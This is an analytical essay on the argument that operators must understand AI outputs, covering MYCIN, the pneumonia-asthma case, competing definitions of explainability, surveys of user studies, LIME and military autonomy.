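# Must operators understand AI outputs? The argument for explainability and its undefined terms

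## The argument that operators must understand AI outputs

An AI system is explainable if people can come to understand its outputs. Explainability matters most for systems that advise on serious decisions, such as which patients to admit to hospital, which job applicants to interview or which prisoners to parole. Many of these systems are accurate on average but give no reasons. The operator is the person who must still act on the output, such as a doctor who reads a risk score or a recruiter who reads a ranking. The patient and the applicant are decision subjects, the people the decision is about, and they may have a claim to an explanation for separate reasons.

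An explainability requirement is a rule that permits the use of a system only if someone can explain its outputs to certain people. A common defence of such rules starts from the operator's position:

1. Operators are responsible for what they do with a system's output.
2. They can use an output responsibly only if they can tell when it is wrong.
3. They can tell when it is wrong only if they understand why the system produced it.
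4. So the system must be explainable to its operators.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, note that expert users such as clinicians and remote pilots may be legally and morally accountable for what happens when they act on a prediction. Miller (2019), in *Explainable artificial intelligence*, argues that a person who overrules an automated decision has to understand why it is wrong. To show why high accuracy does not remove this need, he supposes that one person in a million needs a certain operation and that a model that is 99% accurate screens a million people. The model will wrongly recommend surgery to about 10,000 of them. A surgeon who knows the base rate knows that nearly all the recommendations are mistaken, but not which ones. Miller thinks that looking at the reasons for the recommendations would help identify many of the mistaken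 ones.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is not obviously true. A doctor who sees a patient struggling to breathe can disregard a low-risk score without knowing how it was produced. Miller grants that people can sometimes overrule a system without an explanation, though he doubts that they can do it often when the system weighs thousands of variables. Even if the premise is true, it makes understanding necessary for catching errors but not sufficient. An operator could fully understand an explanation and still not notice that the output is wrong.

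For these reasons, the fairest reading of the argument is that it gives a prima facie reason for explainability, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs or undercuts it. A competing consideration outweighs the reason if it is stronger, even though the reason still applies. This could happen if the only system accurate enough to save lives is one that nobody can explain. Something undercuts the reason if it makes the reason no longer apply, for instance if operators catch just as many errors by other means.

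The argument also leaves open who must understand an AI system, what they must understand about it, and how well. If a hospital buys a system for scoring incoming patients, the person who must understand it could be the triage nurse, the consultant who signs the admission, or the staff who chose and installed the software. They might have to understand one patient's score (usually called a local explanation), the behaviour of the whole model (a global explanation), or the data behind it. Their understanding could also vary in depth, since a nurse who can repeat the top three risk factors knows less than one who can predict how the score would change for the next patient.

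The argument also doesn't settle what explanations are for. Premise 2 mentions catching errors, but people also want explanations so that staff will accept a system or learn from it. "Must" could mean that the hospital may not switch the system on without an explanation, that it needs a good reason to do so, or only that an explainable system is preferable, other things being equal. Two people can therefore agree on all four lines above and write requirements that have almost nothing in common.

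### Opacity and the kinds of explanation

A system is opaque when its inputs and outputs are known but the reasons for a given output are not. According to Miller, engineers understand the algorithm that builds the model but often cannot say why the model reached a particular decision, because the decision combines thousands or even millions of variables and human working memory can handle about five to seven. Inspecting the model may not help much either. McDermid and colleagues point out that its internal structure may not match the features a person would use to make the same judgement.

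The alternative is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. For example, a screening tool for job applications might give two points for a relevant degree and one point for each year of experience, and shortlist anyone with at least four points. Anyone can check by hand that an applicant with a relevant degree and one year of experience gets three points and misses the shortlist.

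Nobody can do this with an opaque model, so researchers use a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces after the model has run. A common kind, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the output. For the applicant above, the degree contributed two points and the experience one. When the model is opaque, the method has to estimate these shares from outside. Miller describes a version that makes 100 copies of an application, changes only the name of the university in each, and runs them through the model. If the result never changes, the university did not matter for this applicant.

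A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Here, the explanation is that the applicant would have made the list with one more year of experience. Miller gives the example of an invented screening tool that rejects a female computer scientist. The counterfactual method finds a similar application that the tool would accept, in which her hobby is chess instead of gymnastics and her volunteering for women's engineering groups is gone, while her degree and experience are almost unchanged. An HR team can see the problem without knowing anything about neural networks.

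### From MYCIN to the ethics codes

The argument predates the opaque models people now apply it to. It developed through work on MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. MYCIN used if-then rules that medical experts supplied. One rule was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*.

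*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984), a retrospective chapter by MYCIN's developers, traces the program's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a command that displayed the rule in use, in programming code. The team then noticed that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. They took a more ambitious goal from a 1973 essay by G. Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a program for diagnosing kidney failure. Gorry wanted programs to lay out their facts and steps of deduction so that medical experts could correct them and help improve the program. The MYCIN team extended this idea about building software to operators, the physicians who would only consult the program.

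*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a physician asks MYCIN to explain its reasoning. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, and the rule it is trying. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also did not start in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN prints the higher-level rule that uses the category to identify the organism. The HOW command traces the reasoning back down. When the physician uses it to ask how MYCIN established the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number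 of the earlier question.

These explanations displayed the rules the program had actually run, so they did not rely on a separate method whose account might differ from what the program did. But the rules did not contain the medical knowledge that justified them, so a physician could see that a hospital infection counted against enterobacteria without learning why. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists this among the main sources of MYCIN's poor answers. The problem was worst for students, who did not already know the medicine.

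The same chapter states the argument from responsibility almost in its modern form. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of their actions, so they must understand why a consultant program's recommendations are appropriate, and sometimes the program must persuade them. The chapter gives five overlapping reasons for explanation (understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion), which can conflict. An explanation is useful for debugging if it helps a doctor spot bad advice, but persuading the doctor is good only if the advice is right.

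The developers also had survey evidence. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), asked 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions to physicians rated highest, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, and never making an error in treatment planning averaged −0.25. These ratings roughly fit the argument, since people who expect mistakes can use a way to check for them, but they would also fit doctors who simply want to stay in charge.

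The sample was narrow, though. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians who answered a mailing to 149. (The 1984 chapter gives the total as 200.) Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, although in their recommendations they see no reason why a national survey would give very different results. The questionnaire also measured only what physicians said they wanted, so it could not show whether explanations make them better at catching errors.

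Later writers have used this history to show what happens when systems don't explain their decisions. Miller writes that doctors rejected early expert systems that were great at diagnosis because the doctors could not understand the systems' decisions. MYCIN fits this account poorly, because it could explain its decisions in detail and still never entered clinical use. Doctors may well have required explanations, but they clearly required other things too.

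The modern research field grew quickly from about 2017, once neural networks with millions of parameters had displaced hand-written rules. A large programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did much to set its agenda. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, quote David Gunning of DARPA, who described the aim as techniques that enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The programme also aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high. The word "appropriately" improves on the MYCIN developers' talk of acceptance and persuasion, because appropriate trust includes distrust when the system is wrong. But Gunning's formula doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain that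 it omits other purposes, such as fairness and the search for causes.

The demand then appeared in ethics codes and policy documents, sometimes under the name "explicability". The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the British academy of sciences, collects several examples. A House of Lords committee called intelligible systems "a fundamental necessity" if AI is to become a trusted tool in society, and the European Union's expert group on AI asked for more work on ways to achieve explainability. By then the reasons given included public trust, protection against bias, legal compliance and better engineering, as well as the operator's need to check an output. The Royal Society notes that the terms are used inconsistently and warns that a plausible explanation can mislead users about how well a system works.

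### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

The example that has probably done most to make the argument persuasive comes from a project of the mid-1990s. Its goal was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), tell the story. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived; guessing scores 0.5.)

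The researchers also tried a system that learned readable rules, but it was less accurate. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule looked absurd because doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk of dying was lower than the general population's. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, adds that such patients probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. The hospital needed to know what would happen to these patients without this care, but the data only showed what happened when they received it. If a model scored asthma patients as low-risk, the hospital could have sent them home. Tests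 on further patients from the same records would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) describes how the research team found the error. They saw the rule, thought it strange, and asked the project's doctors about it at the next meeting. The doctors worked out the explanation. No model had yet been used in patient care.

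The team then shelved the neural network, though nobody had seen the asthma pattern in it. They inferred that the network must have learned the pattern because the rule learner had. They knew several ways to correct for asthma, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried about other errors they had no way of finding. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, and the network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. The team therefore used logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see its weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive, or to zero.

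Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted an interpretable model of a newer type. It computes the log-odds of death as a sum:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for a single feature such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features such as age and cancer. A doctor can look at every curve separately. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of death of roughly 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point alone raises the risk to about 23%. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data, so in this case making the model legible did not reduce its accuracy.

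The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and Caruana later mentions heart disease as well. The researchers suspect that early and aggressive treatment also explains these other patterns. The rule learner of the 1990s had missed them, which supports the team's worry about unknown errors. It also means that a readable model is an unreliable guide to what an opaque model has learned from the same data.

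The case is strong evidence that someone should be able to inspect a medical model before a hospital uses it, but weaker evidence for premise 3, which is about operators. Developers found the error with help from doctors on the project, and they found it by examining a general rule rather than the score of a patient in front of them. Reading the rule was not enough, because they also had to know how hospitals treat asthma and what the prediction was for. Caruana remarks that an insurer who wanted to forecast deaths under existing care would be right to keep the asthma term.

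An emergency doctor might have caught the mistake if a low score had come with the note "asthma lowers risk". Nobody tested this, and Caruana's later experience suggests that many operators would not have read the note. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, he said that clinicians should help build and vet a model from early on, but that many end users never want to look at it. They want a red, yellow or green light, he said, and would click for more only when the model strongly disagrees with what they were about to do.

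## Finding out what a paper means by explainability

Caruana's team wanted a readable model so that developers and doctors could find and correct its errors. Other researchers are often less definite. They may call a system explainable, interpretable or transparent without saying who will understand it or what that person will do differently as a result.

An author's choice of word tells a reader very little about which property the author means. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists 17 terms that researchers often use interchangeably, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking". It also reports circular definitions, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it", and authors who treat the meaning as obvious. Other writers do distinguish between the terms, but they disagree on how. Some call models interpretable and their outputs explainable,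 while others use "interpretable" only for models that people can follow directly, and not for post-hoc explanations. Here, "explainability" stands for whatever property an author claims under any of these names.

### Six definitions compared

A usable definition of explainability specifies the audience (who must understand), the object or explanandum (what they must understand), the standard (how well) and the purpose (what the understanding is for). The table compares six definitions on these four points. They come from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), an article by Biran and Cotton whose definition Miller adopts, Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, and Sokol and Flach.

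| Definition | Audience | Object | Standard | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton: a human can comprehend the mechanism a model uses ("transparency") | Open: any human | Fixed: the model's mechanism | Partly fixed: three levels, the strictest being that a person can work through the entire model | Open |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: the ability to explain or present a system in understandable terms to a human ("interpretability") | Open: any human | Open: anything about the system | Open: "understandable" | Open |
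| Biran and Cotton, and Miller: how far an observer can understand the cause of a decision | Open: any observer | Fixed: the cause of a decision | Open: a matter of degree, with no threshold | Open |
| Rudin: the model obeys structural knowledge of its domain ("interpretable") | Open | Fixed: the model itself | Fixed once experts list the constraints, for example that one quantity may only rise with another | Open |
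| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: for a given audience, the system produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand | The user of the definition must name one | Fixed: the model's functioning | Open: whatever that audience finds clear | Open |
| Sokol and Flach: insights that lead to understanding | The user of the definition must name one, and consider what it already knows | Open: data, model or prediction | Partly fixed: questioning can test the understanding | Open |

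These differences can change how a real system is judged. Caruana and colleagues' later pneumonia model meets Lipton's middle level, which concerns the parts of a model, because a person can inspect each of its curves. It fails his strictest level because hardly anyone could add up all the curves in their head. The model's asthma term counts against it under Rudin's definition because the term contradicts what doctors know about asthma, but counts in its favour under Lipton's because people can see the term.

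Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, so a model can't be judged explainable until someone specifies the audience. They point out that even logistic regression, which a statistician can read directly, may need further explanation for people without statistical training. Sokol and Flach make a similar point about decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A small tree is transparent and explainable to someone who knows how to read it. A very large tree is just as open to inspection, but many people can't reason about it.

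None of the six definitions includes a purpose beyond understanding, although Gunning's formula for DARPA did. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat purposes separately, sorting the papers they reviewed under nine goals. They found that these papers almost never fully agreed on the goals. The most common was "informativeness", which they attach to more than 100 papers and to every audience. They attach trustworthiness, which several authors call the primary aim, to nine. A goal as broad as informativeness gives a hospital little help in deciding whether an explanation works.

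### How often researchers define explainability or test it

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, examined recent papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched abstracts for four keywords and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that claimed explainability as their main subject. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers selected.

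According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of explainability or interpretability, and 11% claimed to have run a user study, but 56% claimed to test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model.

The team checked 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question by hand and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). Because this is a small sample from more than 12,000 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The check also averaged only about one pair per question, too few to show which questions the model got wrong most often. Errors at this rate would not overturn the 77% figure, but they could badly distort the two 11% figures. A 12% error rate means about 74 mistaken answers per question, which is more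 than the roughly 65 user studies the model counted.

The wording of the questions matters even more. If researchers write in plain English that they want to help radiologists catch missed tumours, but give no formal mathematical definition, their paper falls among the other 89%, although its purpose is clear. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. None of their 20 questions covered whether a paper named an audience, and the model classified 76% of papers as claiming some concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or improving its performance. The count is therefore good evidence that formal definitions are rare, but much weaker evidence that papers have no stated purpose.

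The figures also depend on which conferences are sampled. When the same questions were applied to 79 computer-vision papers and 108 language-processing papers from two 2025 conferences, about 19% and 20%, respectively, had user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they say user studies are more common.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of publications, for English-language papers with a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Excluding reviews, they found 18,254 papers. A second search kept only the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user test" or "end-user feedback".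 They scored these by hand and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 included a test of the method with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

But the team did not score the other 18,001 papers. The second search also omitted the word "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 40 nurses" and used none of the listed phrases. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey that searched for "user study", covers 97 papers that assessed explanations with people. Suh and colleagues' count is therefore a minimum, which supports "at least 0.7%" rather than the claim in their title. They argue that the share would reach only 7% even if their search had missed nine out of ten relevant papers. That is possible, but an earlier review they cite, of 300 papers from top AI conferences, found that one in five included an evaluation with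 users.

Even among on-topic papers whose titles or abstracts used terms for human testing, 109 (46%) reported no human test of the method, which may be the more informative number.

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, started from the other end, with 607 explainability papers that did contain user studies. That is nearly five times the number Suh and colleagues found, another sign that their count is too low. Because every paper in the sample had a user study, the review can't show how common such studies are. What it can show is their quality. Most could not be reproduced, did not discuss their limitations, lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, or had little resemblance to real users and real settings. (A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the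 output. If it works as well as the real one, the content of the real one made no difference.)

Other reviewers report similar faults. Suh and colleagues note that 13 of their 128 papers didn't give the number of participants, and that many evaluations amounted to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) adds that many user studies don't report how familiar participants were with AI. As a result, even a paper that tested a method on people often doesn't show which audience the method suits.

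Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people who work with these methods. They excluded nine who had used only interpretable models. Of the remaining 34, 71% were academics. Respondents answered questions about a recent project and could give several answers to each. Twenty had wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug or improve a model, while only three mentioned compliance with regulations. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, but 26 thought the method had helped them moderately or significantly.

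Some researchers value explanations they don't know how to check. The sample is too small and too academic to show how common this is in hospitals or banks. Moshkovitz and colleagues also concede that people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer.

### Why purposes go unstated

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before setting objectives. The large share of new methods fits this account. So does the response to a 2023 workshop that one of the team organised with others specifically to attract papers on applications. They were surprised by how few they received, he writes in Srinivas (2026), *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. The reason could be what journals and conferences reward. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), publishing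 culture discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially methods that fail, because such papers contain nothing new.

This is plausible, but the 77% doesn't establish it. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not look at the order in which researchers worked, or compare explainability papers with other machine-learning papers, which may propose new methods just as often. Some of the problem may not be specific to explainability. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, Suh's team reports that researchers in medicine, privacy and security described the same lack of testing in their fields.

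Another explanation is that user studies cost more. Researchers can run a faithfulness test on a computer, but a user study needs participants, and a realistic one may need doctors or pilots. People who have run such studies confirm that they are slow. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), a report by one such group, calls rigorous evaluation in real settings "important but hard". Suh and colleagues found several papers with only two or three domain experts as participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer evidence that cost deters researchers, but they describe it as anecdotal.

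Researchers may substitute a proxy to save effort, measuring something easier that they hope correlates with the real benefit. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, complains that many papers stop at proxies such as faithfulness, or whether people say they find an explanation intuitive. But saving effort can't explain why a paper fails to name its audience, because naming one takes a sentence.

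Suh and colleagues found more direct evidence that authors relied on intuition instead of a definition. Some authors claimed that their system was explainable by design and so needed no human test. Others treated an explanation as obviously understandable because it was short or in ordinary language, but Suh and colleagues reply that short texts in a reader's own language can still be confusing. They don't report how many of the 109 untested papers relied on this reasoning, so its frequency is unknown. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, five of the 34 respondents assumed without checking that their explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

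Finally, "explainability" may be used for too many audiences. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, observe that some projects aim at end users who want trust, others at developers who want to find bugs, and others at regulators who want accountability. Single projects also mix audiences. When the survey asked for the intended audience, the 34 respondents gave 48 answers. Mixed audiences may cause authors to leave their purpose unstated, but this is conjecture. The cause could also run the other way, if authors keep the purpose vague to appeal to everyone. Afroogh and colleagues suspect that the field's defenders similarly use the ambiguity to stay flexible when critics evaluate their work.

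### Whether useful methods can come before definitions

A defender of the field could accept most of this and deny that it is a problem. Engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone had a good theory of them, and explainability might develop the same way. MYCIN's history gives this some support, since its explanations grew out of a debugging aid not designed for physicians. The survey also supports it, if the 26 people who said their methods helped were right.

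Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, predictive accuracy on shared benchmarks, so researchers could tell which ideas worked before knowing why. They think explainability lacks such a measure and that more methods will probably add to the confusion. Their 34 respondents named 40 different methods, including 16 kinds of feature attribution, and eight respondents said they had not known which method to choose.

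This is a good reply to the hope that definitions will emerge if researchers carry on, but it supports agreed tests more than formal definitions. ImageNet, a contest in classifying photographs, let researchers measure progress in computer vision without first defining vision, and Srinivas hopes for a similar challenge in explainability. Someone choosing software for a hospital should therefore prefer a paper with a realistic test, even if its aim is informal, to one that offers a precise definition but no test.

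### Reading a paper, with LIME as the example

A reader who wants to know whether a paper supports an explainability requirement can look for four things:

1. The audience. Find out who acts on the output in the paper's motivating example, and then who took part in the experiments. These are often different people. If the authors write only "users" or "humans", they have not named an audience.
2. The object. Check what the method actually produces, which may be an account of one output, of the whole model or of the data. The title and abstract may promise more than this.
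3. The claimed benefit. Try to write it as a comparison: "With the explanation, these people will do this task better than without it." If nothing in the paper completes the sentence, the authors have assumed the benefit. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for authors which treats "helps trust" as too vague for the same reason.
4. The test of that benefit. Ask whether the result could have gone against the authors, and whether they measured the benefit or a proxy. A faithfulness test supports a claim about the explanation and the model. It is no evidence that an operator will catch more errors.

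A paper can lack some of these and still be good research. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work on model internals done mainly for scientific understanding. But such a paper is weak support for a rule that operators must understand AI outputs.

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known feature attribution methods. Like the method Miller describes, LIME runs altered copies of an input, such as an email with some words deleted, through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. Each word's weight in the sum serves as its share of the prediction.

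In the paper's opening example, the explanation is for a doctor. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME presents the sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The participants in the experiments, however, were crowd workers recruited online and graduate students who had studied machine learning.

LIME explains a single prediction, although Ribeiro and colleagues add a procedure that selects a few predictions to give an impression of the whole model. The user must decide which altered copies count as close to the original, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that LIME does not make explicit what aspect of the explanation this choice is meant to control. Two hospitals with different settings could get different explanations of the same prediction.

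The claimed benefit is trust, in two senses. People should be better at deciding whether to act on a prediction and whether to deploy a model. Both claims can be stated as comparisons, so the paper does better on this point than many later ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the two benefits in very different ways. They tested trust in a model with people. In one experiment, 27 students saw the outputs of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. For trust in a single prediction, the researchers used simulated users. They labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and had the simulated user reject any prediction that would change if those features were removed from LIME's weighted sum. This can show that an explanation contains the information needed to spot a bad prediction,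 but not that a doctor would notice it, and premise 3 concerns the doctor's decision about one patient.

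## Deciding who must understand, and what is to be explained to them

The doctor in LIME's opening example wants to know whether to trust a diagnosis. An engineer might read the same explanation to find out why the model fails on some patients, and the patient might want to know what to do next. An explanation that helps one of them can be useless to the others, so an explainability requirement has to specify who the explanation is for and what question it should answer.

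Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed more than 100 publications that call for explainability. They sort the people involved into users (here, operators), developers, affected parties (decision subjects), regulators, and deployers, such as a manager who introduces a diagnosis system at her hospital. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, distinguishes people by the questions they ask. He uses a framework from cognitive science that separates questions about what a system does and why from questions about how it does it and where in the machine. On his account, a good explanation answers the question a person needs answered to do their job.

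In a bank that uses a model to score loan applications, the questions might look like this:

| Person | Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (loan officer) | Should I follow this score? | Signs that the model is wrong about this applicant |
| Developer | Why does the model make this kind of error? | The model's workings and its training data |
| Auditor or regulator | Does the bank treat applicants lawfully? | The model's behaviour across many applicants, and records of what staff did with the scores |
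| Deployer (bank manager) | Will the system work here, and will staff use it? | Tests on the bank's own customers and staff |
| Decision subject (applicant) | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I change? | The factors in this one case, and the changes that would reverse the result |

These interests can conflict. Langer and colleagues give the example of a candidate who asks why she scored low on a hiring test, when the answer might help later candidates game it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it. A regulator would consider that a success, while the company would consider it a failure. Their review is more useful for identifying the people involved than for working out what each one needs, because most of the publications it covers only claim that explanations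 help. When a publication didn't name a group, the team mostly used common sense to assign its goals to one.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives a reason to put the operator first. He thinks ethics codes demand explanations so that a human can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decision, and the person using the system is the one who can do that. A heat map of a brain scan may help a physician check a diagnosis but would probably mean nothing to the patient. A loan applicant who learns that her debts are high relative to her income still can't tell whether they are high enough to justify a refusal. If she has a moral claim to an explanation, it doesn't depend on her ability to catch errors.

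### What militaries ask of operators

Weapons are a hard case for the operator argument because an operator's mistake can kill people, and there may be only seconds to prevent it. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a key factor in the responsible use of autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without human intervention.

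The American wording is more careful about who must understand what. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A separate standard requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", and the example given is a clear indication of actions, not of reasons.

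In an annotated copy of the directive published by the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre notes that the explainability clause was new and connects it with the rise of deep learning and the department's ethical principles for AI. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, drafted those principles in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* and asked for "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. The directive's "relevant personnel" could include operators, but the clause doesn't require that.

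So the American policy is compatible with Wood's view that soldiers need to predict what a system will do, while designers and troubleshooters need to know why it does it. He begins with weapons without AI, such as missiles that home in on radar signals. A soldier who knows when such a missile works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly without being able to explain why it homes in on a particular target.

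For opaque systems, Wood's argument depends on the human's role. If nobody is watching the weapon, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle of approach, temperature and kind of light that might affect the system, so it would be either too long to use or too short to rely on. If a soldier can intervene, the explanation has to come during a fight. A short one will leave out subtle factors, and a full one may require a computer scientist's training to understand.

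Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and give the system to people who barely know it. The worry is reasonable, but he offers no experiment to show that this happens.

Wood's alternative is to treat an opaque system like a combat dog. A handler can't look inside the dog's mind, but after long training together he predicts its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who knows more about dogs in general. Wood gives the example of his own dog, Buddy, whose sniffing he can sort into six kinds. If he told a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster and more frantically when the dog knows there is food, the stranger would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" Wood therefore wants each opaque system to have a dedicated handler who has trained with it.

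The example is persuasive about the value of familiarity, but it doesn't show that a handler can do without knowing why the dog is acting as it is. Wood distinguishes most of the six kinds by Buddy's reasons. Buddy may be sniffing because a female dog came by, because he thinks there might be food, or because he knows there is. Wood says the reason affects what he has to do as the handler. He understands the dog's motives without knowing anything about its neurons. This fits premise 3 of the operator argument, that people can tell when an output is wrong only if they understand why the system produced it. The example does cast doubt on the assumption that such understanding must come from an explanation attached to the output, rather than from months of working together.

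Wood's other main example is Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner that the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook for a fighter and shot down, killing 290 people. He blames poor teamwork, a poor interface and overconfidence in the ship's combat system, rather than a lack of understanding of how that system worked. If he is right, explainability would not have prevented this disaster, though it could still prevent others.

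### Predicting failures in new conditions

A track record is evidence of how a system performs under the conditions in which the record was collected. The classifier in the LIME experiment, for example, told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An operator who had only seen it classify wolves in snow and huskies on grass would have found it reliable and had no reason to expect it to misclassify a husky in snow. Someone who knew that the classifier relied on snow could have predicted that failure.

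Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, describes a military version of the problem, in which a reconnaissance system performs well in Ukraine and an army then takes it to a desert. Its operators could be suspicious without knowing how it works, because anyone can see that a desert is different. In this sense, people can know that their predictions have become unreliable even when they don't know what will go wrong.

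That is useful, but only when people notice the relevant change. A neural network might make errors with a new camera whose pictures look the same to a human. Being cautious about every new condition is also wasteful, since most will turn out to be harmless.

The comparison with dogs is weakest here. Handlers know hunger and fear from their own lives and from other dogs, which helps them guess how a dog will react in an unfamiliar place. They have no such background for a neural network. A software update can also change a system overnight and make its handler's experience out of date, which doesn't happen with a dog. Wood sets aside systems that learn during a mission, but updates between missions raise a similar difficulty, and Marijan wants militaries to re-evaluate a system after each update.

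This does not mean that the operator personally has to know the causes. If developers discover that a classifier relies on snow, they can tell operators not to use it in snow. Marijan reports a proposal to confine systems to tested conditions and require a new approval before any other use. The operator then needs to know the rule and recognise when it applies. Such rules cover only the failures that developers have found or the conditions they have tested, so somebody still has to look for the causes. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible as a claim about the whole organisation than about the individual operator.

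In her main reply to Wood, Marijan argues that investigators need some degree of explainability to establish, after a strike kills civilians, whether the system malfunctioned or a human misused it. She cites the US National Academies' distinction between "display transparency", a real-time view of what a system is doing, and explainability, a retrospective account of why it did it. An operator in combat may need only display transparency, but an investigator needs explainability and can't get it unless its designers made the system keep the necessary records.

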